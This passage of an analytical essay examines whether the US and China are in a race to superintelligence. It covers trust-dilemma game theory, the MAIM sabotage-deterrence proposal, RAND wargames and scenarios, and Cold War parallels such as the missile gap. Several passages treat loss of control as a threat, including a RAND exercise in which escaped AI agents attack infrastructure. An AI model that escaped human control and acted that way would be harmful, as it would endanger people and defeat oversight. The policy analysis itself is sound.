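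Elected leaders have controlled nuclear weapons for 80 years without using them to seize power. But nuclear weapons are of little use against a government's own people, and launching them takes the cooperation of many officers, any of whom could refuse. An ASI that did the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check.

The shorter AI Frontiers article *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) treats the three dangers as barriers that a state must clear one after another. A state with an 80% chance of clearing each barrier, independently of the others, would clear all three only about half the time.

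Katzke and Futerman therefore model the contest as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so even weak verification would be enough. But a state that holds back alone is only one point worse off than in a mutual race, although Katzke and Futerman assume that defeat would put it at its enemy's mercy. If that outcome were worth minus 10, the state would need to be about 58% sure that its rival would hold back.

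Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing applies only to people who believe that ASI would give a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a large but limited advantage from AI can answer that rivals would have less reason to attack, and that a system which could not defeat an army would do less harm if it escaped. They accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to ASI. Their argument works against Aschenbrenner's case for racing, but has little force against the more modest claim that countries which fall behind in AI become dependent on others.

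### Citizens and their governments

A common objection is that the argument wrongly assumes that states have the same interests as their citizens. Citizens of both countries might be better off if both governments held back, but each government, seeking power, would still prefer to race while the other held back.

The objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. A nuclear war or an uncontrollable ASI would destroy governments along with their citizens, so rulers have nearly as much reason as anyone else to avoid them. But a leader who expected to control the ASI might welcome the concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman count the loss of liberal democracy as a harm to the American state, which is fair if the state is defined by its constitution. That loss would matter much less to a president who resents Congress, or to the Communist Party leadership, which already governs without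 such checks. The concentration of power is therefore a weak reason for rival governments to hold back, and the case for a trust dilemma has to rest on war and loss of control.

Katzke and Futerman do not assume that states care about humanity. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A state concerned only with its own survival would build ASI, even though this endangers everyone. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%.

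Their conclusion depends more on the assumption that states mainly want security. A state that only wants security gains little by racing against a rival that has stopped. Other scholars of international relations, notably John Mearsheimer, argue that great powers seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure of each other's intentions. A state seeking power in this way could gain more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, which would make the contest a prisoner's dilemma again. Amodei's "eternal 1991" describes more than security, so a Chinese planner could reasonably suspect that Americans want more than that.

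In the RAND paper *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) describes leaders as having special duties to their own citizens but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may favour their own citizens only within that limit. This is a moral argument against a reckless race, and rejecting it would not make a leader irrational in the game-theoretic sense.

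### China falls behind in a RAND scenario

In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a scenario by Pavel and colleagues, the fear of losing could lead to war. The United States pulls ahead in AI and restructures its armed forces to match. It also denies China the advanced chips it needs to share in the economic benefits. Chinese leaders fear economic strangulation, weaker control at home and permanent second place. They might respond by pressing harder for control of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and might threaten to take the island by force.

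The scenario ends there without an attack. It belongs to the category in which AGI development halts, but Pavel and colleagues do not describe how it halts. They assume that a state can stop a rival's progress by controlling essential parts of the AI supply chain. If states could not do this, Pavel and colleagues expect that AGI would spread to many countries, which would probably prevent this crisis and cause others.

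They compare China's position to Japan's in 1941, when American sanctions helped persuade Japanese leaders to attack Pearl Harbor. The comparison fits the chip controls better than it fits AGI. Japan had lost most of its oil supply and went to war partly to seize oilfields in Southeast Asia. China could not capture a chip industry as easily, because Taiwan's factories depend on foreign machines, software and engineers and might not survive an invasion.

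Pavel and colleagues also cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet attack on Iran as evidence that states will take military risks to stop a rival's technology. Both targets were much weaker countries without nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Johnson administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test but decided against it, even though China, unlike today, could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Pavel and colleagues name China's arsenal and its ties to the world economy as reasons for caution, but think they might not be enough if its leaders believed that AGI would decide the future balance of power.

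The belief that AGI would bring a decisive advantage could lead to an attack even if it were false. The invasion of Iraq was meant to remove weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines how far the expectation of AGI could tempt states into war. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper as finding that it could, if people believe in powerful AI. Evidence that AGI would not bring a decisive advantage therefore does little to prevent an attack unless leaders accept it.

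Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might not attack at all, because its leaders could let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. An attack would destroy the research they hoped to acquire. The danger of war is greatest if Beijing believes both that AGI would be decisive and that China could not catch up afterwards. American officials who describe the race in those terms encourage both beliefs.

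### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to create stability. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. Their proposed regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the nuclear balance of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each great power warns the others that it will sabotage any project that comes close to giving one state control of superintelligence. Sabotage could start with covert interference in a model's training and escalate to physical damage to data centres. Expecting this, no state tries to pull far ahead of the others.

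The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter argues that if a state builds superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to intervene whether or not the state keeps control of it. If the state keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' security, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.

The case in which the builder keeps control depends on premise 2. Suppose a rival's project has a 50% chance of bringing it dominance, and sabotage would succeed 60% of the time but carry a 20% risk of war. If war and the rival's dominance would each do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 50 from waiting and 40 from sabotage. Half of the harm from sabotage comes from the risk of war, and half from the chance that it fails and the rival wins anyway. If dominance would do only 25 units of harm, waiting is better, with an expected harm of 12.5 against 25 for sabotage. With these odds, sabotage makes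 sense only if losing the race is at least two-thirds as bad as war. A threat to attack another nuclear power over a modest lead in AI would not be believable.

The risk of losing control of AGI gives rivals a reason to intervene even if no state would gain a lasting advantage from it. But a government worried only about that risk would want to stop unsafe projects, including its own, and might accept a careful one abroad.

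In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr collects the main criticisms, several of which he first made with two RAND colleagues. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no clear threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence unnoticed could use it to block the attack meant to deter it. Both countries would be close to paranoid about each other and ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

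Mazarr's strongest objection is to the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate, so neither had much reason to strike first. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage its rival's project before it is finished, so the side that acts early has an advantage.

Covert sabotage avoids some of these problems, since corrupting a training run is far easier than bombing hundreds of sites and much less likely to start a war. But Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also have small effects. A state that expects to remain undetected is hard to deter. If nobody knows who caused a malfunction, the victim may not learn the lesson the sabotage was supposed to teach.

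What Chinese leaders believe matters as much here as what sabotage could achieve. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China will probably track American projects closely, because their security is too weak to keep it out. But more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If that doubt lasts, Beijing might not threaten sabotage in time, even if the danger were real.

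In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they believed a rival's AI endangered their survival, so governments have only to decide whether to manage such threats with stabilising measures. This is a fair reply to people who dislike the idea of sabotage, but it does not provide the missing threshold. The prediction also applies only to leaders who already accept premise 2. Mazarr finds no sign that either government yet sees the contest this way, and he worries that a doctrine of sabotage would lead them to do so.

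### Whether deterrence is possible at all

According to an article from the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, no threat can stabilise a winner-takes-all race. The winner's monopoly would last almost indefinitely and be fatal to the loser, which creates the same pressure to deploy first as in Tan's model. According to the article, Washington and Beijing are already in Tan's "suicide region" and could escape only by restructuring the game itself, since building more chips and larger models would only bring the crash closer.

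MAIM assumes the same prize as the Lowy article but reaches the opposite conclusion, because Hendrycks and colleagues think a state can stop its rival by sabotage. If they are right, a country that is behind could sabotage its rival instead of launching recklessly. If sabotage doesn't work, the Lowy article's conclusion follows, but only for governments convinced that the winner would take everything and that the rival is about to deploy. The article's claim that Washington and Beijing are already convinced of this is hard to reconcile with China's public emphasis on the wide use of AI.

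### Moving faster to reduce uncertainty

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, disagrees with all of these writers about where the danger lies. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that states miscalculate when they are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. AI makes this worse than nuclear weapons did, because progress is hidden in code and data and can't be counted by satellite. A long approach to AGI would prolong the uncertainty, so a quicker one could be safer.

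She also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for example to estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade or what damage sanctions would do at home. Countries would keep their own systems but could agree on common assumptions and formats, which might make their forecasts more similar even if their aims still differed greatly.

Kreps's argument is much narrower than "race faster". It requires rivals to see enough of each other's progress, through published test results, computing use and hardware audits, and she treats AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. She therefore drops premise 2. She admits that a country which opened up while its rival stayed secret could lose out, and that China might prefer secrecy. Her idea of speed also assumes a longer timeline. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do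 almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

Her main historical example supports openness more than speed. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other. But both had tested atomic bombs by 1949, and the worst crises came later. Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force until 1961, when satellite photographs corrected the error, and faster weapons development would not have supplied those photographs.

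Brundage's evidence of shortened tests is also a problem for Kreps's argument. If competition makes companies and governments hurry and hide their work, approaching AGI faster would shorten the uncertain period but make it harder to see what others are doing. Kreps may still be right about slowing down, since a secret slowdown that a rival cannot check could leave both sides guessing for longer.

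### Preparing to come second

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published at RAND in April 2026, calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to change the pace of AI development. It aims to deter conflict, avoid interrupting American progress and keep as many options open as possible, whoever reaches AGI first. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, so its use of the nuclear analogy is closer to Mazarr's than to that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

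Mueller's chapter of the RAND volume sets out three general ways to discourage an attack on AI projects:

| Approach | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Harden, hide and duplicate data centres; intercept attacks | Costs come first, and attackers can choose the weakest point |
| Threaten | Promise retaliation | Hard to believe for small attacks, and useless if nobody can identify the attacker |
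| Reassure | Share technology; be open about development | Reputations change slowly, and a state can break its promises |

Rideout relies mostly on protection, so it depends less on rivals than a treaty or a threat does. A spare data centre is useful whether or not Beijing believes American promises. Rideout is also less alarming than most military preparations, although weapons designed to counter a rival's AI could still look offensive. The approaches can conflict, because hidden and scattered data centres are harder to attack but harder for a rival to inspect, which would increase the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

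Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist protective measures that make their work less efficient. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives them and the government a competitive reason to accept such measures. He describes the contest partly as a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that had fewer disasters could come out ahead of one with slightly better models.

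Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, also centres on resilience, but adds formal promises between governments not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence gathering and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would offer total dominance. He could be wrong if AI research became largely automated and progress suddenly accelerated, and a government might then have only months to adjust.

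Neither strategy would protect a country from a rival that could disarm everyone else all at once. Frelinger and Mueller are in effect betting that premise 2 is false, or that enough preparation can keep it false. Rideout also does not slow the development of a system that its makers cannot control, and spare data centres would help little if such a system were already running in them.

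## Whether expecting a race helps to cause one

Frelinger and Mueller designed the Rideout strategy because they fear an all-out race to AGI, "driven by expectations" that the first state to reach it will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If expectations drive the race, people who publish scenarios about it may be helping to start it. Critics often make this charge loosely, by calling the race a self-fulfilling prophecy, but nobody can test the charge without defining it exactly.

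### What makes an expectation self-fulfilling

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. One of his examples was a bank run. If a rumour that a sound bank will fail leads all its depositors to withdraw their money at once, the bank does fail, because it has lent out most of that money.

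Let *q* be the chance that China will race to AGI if the United States does not act on an expectation of a race, and let *r* be the chance if the United States does. The expectation is self-fulfilling to the extent that *r* is larger than *q*. If *q* is already 90%, a planner would be right to predict a race even if the United States did not act on the prediction.

Now suppose that *q* is 20% and *r* is 50%. A planner who acted on the expectation and then saw China race would feel vindicated. But in three out of five such cases, China would have held back if the United States had done nothing. The planner sees only what happened after the United States acted, so they cannot tell from the race whether the forecast was correct or self-fulfilling.

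A security dilemma differs from a self-fulfilling expectation because it can begin without anyone expecting a race. A government might secure its networks against criminals and accidentally alarm a neighbour. An expectation can also fulfil itself without causing fear. If American officials say for years that AGI will bring dominance, Beijing might come to believe them and want that dominance for itself. Reassuring Beijing that the United States was peaceful would do little to stop a race that began this way.

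In RAND's model of two countries, a scenario that persuades officials that China is racing changes nothing if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because they would accelerate anyway. In a coordination game, their choice depends on what they expect China to do. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a danger that costs each country 20, the United States should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that China will too. A scenario that lowered its estimate from 70% to 50% would change its best move from holding back to accelerating. If China noticed and also accelerated, each country would end up with 50 instead of 70.

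Scenarios can also change how large the prize seems. In the model, accelerated development depends on what Abraham and colleagues call the "perceived" benefits of being first and on the perceived risks. In the same example, officials who came to value the prize at more than 140 would race even against a rival they believed to be cautious.

### The claim about AI

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) make an early version of the claim that expecting an AI race helps to cause one. They separate the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual one, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also look for other ways to describe the rush to develop powerful AI that would encourage cooperation.

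Paul Scharre of CNAS made a similar argument in Foreign Affairs (2019). He wrote that the real danger was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that any one country would fall behind. Both works appeared before AGI became a common topic in Washington, and their warnings apply to military and commercial AI generally.

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the same claim about AGI in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues) and could become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

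For a scenario to cause a race in this way, five things have to happen:

1. The authors describe a race for a decisive prize.
2. Officials accept the description and act on it.
3. The rival notices what they do.
4. The rival speeds up in response.
5. Analysts take the rival's acceleration as proof that the scenario was right.

The scenario sets clearly supply the description, at least in stories such as The New '90s. The evidence for the other steps is uneven.

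### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND has tested how people respond to AGI scenarios in its Day After AGI exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercises, which last two hours and have 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the reported runs, the players act as senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what the president should do. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts look for the judgements the advice depended on.

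The Two Moonshots scenario is the most directly relevant to racing. In the first turn, players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have crossed a threshold that it equates with AGI, and asks the government for support.

In the six runs that Predd and colleagues summarise, players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Players' views on how large and lasting the advantage would be also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American developers but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

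Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing short of an alliance.

These results fit the claim that a belief in a decisive prize leads officials to recommend racing, but they do not show that a scenario creates the belief. All the players in a run read the same story and drew opposite conclusions, so some of the difference probably came from views they already held. Predd and colleagues' summary does not give the number of players on each side.

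The design also makes it hard to measure the effect of expecting a race. Nobody plays Beijing, so the players cannot learn how China would respond to their advice. The scenario opens with evidence that China is racing. Players could doubt that China would reach AGI in 12 months, and they discussed whether such technical claims were true, but every group received the same report of China's decision. The reported programme is much larger than anything Beijing has announced for AGI.

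RAND has no comparison group that reads a different opening to the scenario. It could create one by telling half the groups that the intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Chinese programme existed. If those groups gave much less aggressive advice, that would be evidence that the stipulated race affects what groups recommend.

The Robot Insurgency exercises come a little closer to such a test. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In four runs, players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had escaped human control, the players wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought the two responses were incompatible.

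In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that escaped AI agents carried out the attack. A government that had blamed China and mobilised its forces would by then have antagonised the country whose help it needed. They also identified measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

This is good evidence that what American decision-makers believe about China can reverse their advice, although the four runs had only 50 players in total, 33 of them analysts at RAND or other research organisations. RAND chose many of the others for their work on AI or interest in it. Smith and colleagues plan to judge which policies are best only after more runs.

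### How far scenarios reach into policy

Officials do take part in these scenarios. Girven, writing for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten more exercises, about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, whose 119 participants included senior government officials. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, members of Congress from two House committees played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent attacked military logistics, then switched to corrupting the data that American officials relied on. Such an exercise can teach useful lessons about defence, but it gives lawmakers no experience of a Beijing that holds back.

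It is much harder to show that scenarios caused any particular policy. Pentagon officials were talking about a race well before RAND began its AGI work in December 2023. CNAS (2021) quotes Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research, who in 2018 called for more spending on AI and said of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it". By 2020 the Air Force's chief buyer was warning about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

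In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, and export controls followed in October. The recent scenario sets came later, so they did not start the policy of staying ahead, though they may have given officials further reasons to continue it. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan that, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

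Beijing almost certainly notices American policy, since Chinese writers discuss Stargate and the chip controls at length. It is much less clear whether Beijing speeds up in response. In *Beyond the Space Race*, an opinion piece from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Scott argues that talk of a race "amplifies fears" of being left behind. Scott points out that DeepSeek has kept innovating around the chip controls, but a company can work around a shortage without racing to AGI.

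Scott also claims that the 2022 controls spurred the European Union to enact its Chips Act. But the European Commission proposed that law in February 2022, eight months before the main controls, so the controls cannot have been its origin. Policies already under way are easy to mistake for reactions, and the same mistake is possible with China, whose large state funds for chips date from 2014.

Beijing may react more to demonstrations than to rhetoric. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Chinese advisers have compared the match's effect on their government to the shock that Sputnik gave the United States, and the State Council published its national AI plan in 2017.

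The critics' own account of China complicates their claim that American expectations will make China race. If the race is still largely a fiction, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, then years of American talk about it have not yet made China race. The talk may need more time to take effect, especially as the idea of a race to AGI reached Congress as a formal proposal only in November 2024. China's leaders might also be racing already if the country had enough chips. But for now, the critics' claim is a prediction, with little evidence that it is already coming true.

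### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project is often the first example people give of a race that began with a mistaken belief about a rival. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had good reasons for alarm in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Szilard helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger. But in 1942, the year the US Army took over the American project, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research.

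The expectation of a German bomb did not help to bring one about. It sped up American work, but that work could not provoke Germany, because German leaders knew almost nothing about it. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies in Britain had sent similar warnings. The Soviet Union restarted its own research within about a year, well before the bombing of Hiroshima.

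The Manhattan Project helped to cause a Soviet race for the bomb, but this was not a self-fulfilling expectation, because the United States had not started the project expecting to race the Soviet Union. Similarly, a secret American AGI project meant to get ahead of China could frighten Russia into sabotage, or one begun as a precaution against terrorists could persuade China to race.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 once he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but hardly anyone else did. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If Rotblat remembered correctly, Groves saw the Soviet Union as a rival months before investigators in Strasbourg showed that Germany was not racing to build a bomb.

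### The missile gap

The supposed missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a better test, because the Americans misjudged the Soviet Union, which later did build up its forces. Daniel Ellsberg, who then worked at RAND, wrote in a 2017 memoir that American experts believed they were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". Many of those experts had lived through the race against Germany, which had also turned out to be one-sided. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes Ellsberg as a warning against alarmism.

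In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a committee under Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report. It warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959, and proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years. Eisenhower rejected most of the proposals, partly because American spy planes had found few signs of a large Soviet missile force.

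Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet Union, American intelligence agencies estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Ellsberg later gave the true number as four.

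The correction came too late to stop the build-up. Kennedy had already sped up missile production, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its inferiority, and after withdrawing them, built intercontinental missiles in large numbers. It overtook the United States around 1970, creating the kind of gap Americans had feared in 1957.

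Robert McNamara, who had directed the American build-up as secretary of defense, said in a September 1967 speech that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to it. He thought Soviet planners had feared that the Americans would eventually be able to destroy their forces in a first strike. His admission is the strongest evidence in either case that expecting a race helped to cause one, though he was describing Soviet motives from outside.

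The American error may have made the Soviet build-up larger and faster, but it was not the only cause. The Soviet Union kept building for years after the United States had stopped at 1,054 missiles, and the humiliation over Cuba and the ambitions of Soviet missile designers would probably have produced a larger force anyway.

Eisenhower's decision also shows that a frightening forecast does not have to lead to a race. He and Kennedy heard much the same warning, but Eisenhower had better information than the public and was willing to be called complacent. Participants in Two Moonshots similarly wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage.

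### The case for publishing warnings anyway

Defenders of the scenarios can reply that the rivalry came first, so the scenarios did not cause all of it. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that talk of a race reflects real changes in strategy, including competition between companies for researchers and China's ambition to lead the world in AI. China's 2017 plan referred to a first-mover advantage years before RAND drew up its grid.

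This reply is sound for competition over AI in general, but weaker for the idea that the first state to reach AGI will permanently dominate the others. Chinese public policy does not clearly reflect that idea, and Americans can still spread it, regardless of who started the wider rivalry.

Warnings can also prevent what they describe. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Kennedy's forecast was one of many pressures for the treaty, and other causes, including American and Soviet protection of their allies, also helped hold the number down. But if he had stayed silent for fear of encouraging proliferation, the case for a treaty would have been harder to make.

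Kennedy warned of a danger that every government would face if many of them built bombs, so the natural response was a common limit. But people who warned of the missile gap encouraged building more missiles, because the danger they described came from being behind.

RAND's AGI Coup, in which haste leads to a loss of control, gives readers a reason to slow down. In the two-country model, they may put a higher value on *c*, the cost of a disaster. The New '90s shows readers how much the winner gains, so they may put a higher value on *A*, the prize. A set of scenarios that includes both kinds can pull officials in either direction, as Two Moonshots did with a single story.

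Girven says that the aim of the exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". Measures such as protecting power grids and improving the government's ability to test AI models need not provoke a rival. But a plan to outspend a Chinese programme that exists only in the exercise could, because Beijing would see the spending but not the scenario that prompted it.

Keeping the scenarios secret would not solve the problem, because governments would still plan for a race and outsiders could not challenge their assumptions. Rivals might also take the silence as a sign of secret weapons work, as Flerov did when he noticed the missing papers on fission.

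## How the scenario sets depict cooperation and restraint

A government that expects its rival to hold back has more reason to hold back itself, so it matters whether the scenarios officials read ever show a rival doing so. Some do, but authors use "cooperation" both for treaties between rivals and for groups of allies that exclude their rivals, and such a group can be part of a race.

### Six kinds of cooperation

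- In an alliance against a rival, friendly states pool their strengths to stay ahead of a state outside the group.
- In limited safety cooperation, rivals keep developing AI but work together to avoid accidents. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In a negotiated slowdown, rivals agree on limits, such as a cap on computing power, and go on developing AI within them.
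- In a verified halt, rivals agree to stop developing AI beyond some level, and each can check that the others have stopped.
- In joint development, states build AGI together, much as European countries jointly run the particle physics laboratory CERN.
- In parallel restraint without a treaty, each government limits its own programme and expects others to do the same. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would scrap or withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

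Only some forms of cooperation slow AGI development. Members of an alliance usually want to go faster, and rivals who share safety research may not change their pace.

RAND's eight scenarios, by Pavel and colleagues, include an alliance and a treaty. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out four possible trajectories, one of which is a worldwide halt.

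| Kind of cooperation | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Alliance against a rival | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads (RAND) |
| Limited safety cooperation | Diplomacy (CFG) |
| Negotiated slowdown | The Corked Bottle (RAND); both endings of Diplomacy (CFG) |
| Verified halt | Off Switch and Halt (MIRI); Multipolar World, for some military AI (CFG) |
| Joint development | No scenario |
| Parallel restraint without a treaty | Threat of Sabotage (MIRI); Decentralised Mayhem, for open models only (CFG) |

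None of Cass-Beggs and da Mota's five scenarios from the Canadian workshop is about restraint, although the recommendations repeatedly call for it. The four phases of the CNAS scenario also include no period in which both the United States and China hold back.

The absence of joint development is surprising, because some of RAND's interviewees favoured a "CERN for AI", a single multilateral body that would build AGI. Others doubted that it could work and wanted the United States to keep a permanent lead with a few trusted partners. Pavel and colleagues wrote a scenario for the US-led approach but not for the multilateral one. CFG's scenarios include a body nicknamed "CERN for AI", but it manages European safety research and does not build AGI.

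A scenario about restraint is most useful to a planner if it explains what causes governments to agree, what they limit, how they check on each other, and how the arrangement ends.

### An alliance that shuts rivals out

Pavel and colleagues open their set with "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" because it reflects what many policymakers and technologists hope will happen. In it, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. American and European regulators then agree on common rules that let companies use it quickly in both markets. The rules also deny adversaries the technology and the chips and data needed to make it. China and Russia cannot take full advantage of their own breakthroughs, and the gap between them and the West widens.

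The United States needs this cooperation because it does not control the whole chip supply chain and cannot cut China off alone, so a split among the allies would undermine the scenario. But nobody in it cooperates with China, and Pavel and colleagues do not describe how Beijing reacts. In their Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, denying China chips helps push it towards threatening war. The coalition scenario avoids such a crisis partly because its AGI favours neither attackers nor defenders, so the military balance does not change suddenly. The allies could not bring this about by agreement.

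In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues use the coalition to illustrate how successful governance depends on trust between major powers and on institutions that can monitor compliance. But in the scenario, the trust is between the United States and its allies, and no institution monitors compliance. The scenario is a plausible account of how allies could win a race, but it doesn't show how Washington and Beijing could govern AGI together.

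### A treaty that both sides evade

The Corked Bottle is the only one of RAND's eight scenarios in which the United States and China sign an agreement about AGI. After an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, alarmed governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors watch their data centres. The United States and China both get around its requirements and keep funding AGI, because they think the potential advantage is too great to give up.

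The monitoring is patchy, so each government suspects the other and looks for indirect signs of cheating, such as scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth. These signs would mostly appear too late, after the cheating had succeeded. Both armed forces explore uses for AGI but struggle to test whether it is safe. The scenario ends with each power considering whether to break the treaty openly or to use systems close to AGI in peacetime military operations.

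The treaty slows both powers significantly and keeps AGI away from nonstate groups. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI remains expensive or difficult to build, so a treaty has to restrain only a few developers.

The treaty in The Corked Bottle does not stop AGI development, although RAND puts the scenario in the part of its grid where development "is halted". Pavel and colleagues define that outcome as one in which AGI has no impact on geopolitics, and they include cases where the risk seems so great that no actor pursues the technology to maturity. In The Corked Bottle, two actors are pursuing it, and their contest has made world politics highly unstable. The only other scenario in that part of the grid is Mushroom Cloud Computing, which RAND labels "War". An official relying on the set would conclude that development stops either through a treaty that everyone breaks or through a conflict.

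In the draft that RAND showed its interviewees, by contrast, AGI development did halt. Pavel and colleagues do not explain why both powers cheat in the final version. The likely reason is that the experts interviewed doubted that international governance was feasible, mainly because of national interests and the speed of technological change. They also said that cooperation was unlikely to succeed if Washington and Beijing did not trust each other. These doubts are reasonable, but the interviewees disagreed widely, and the revision turned the set's only successful halt into a failure.

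### Whether the treaty has to fail

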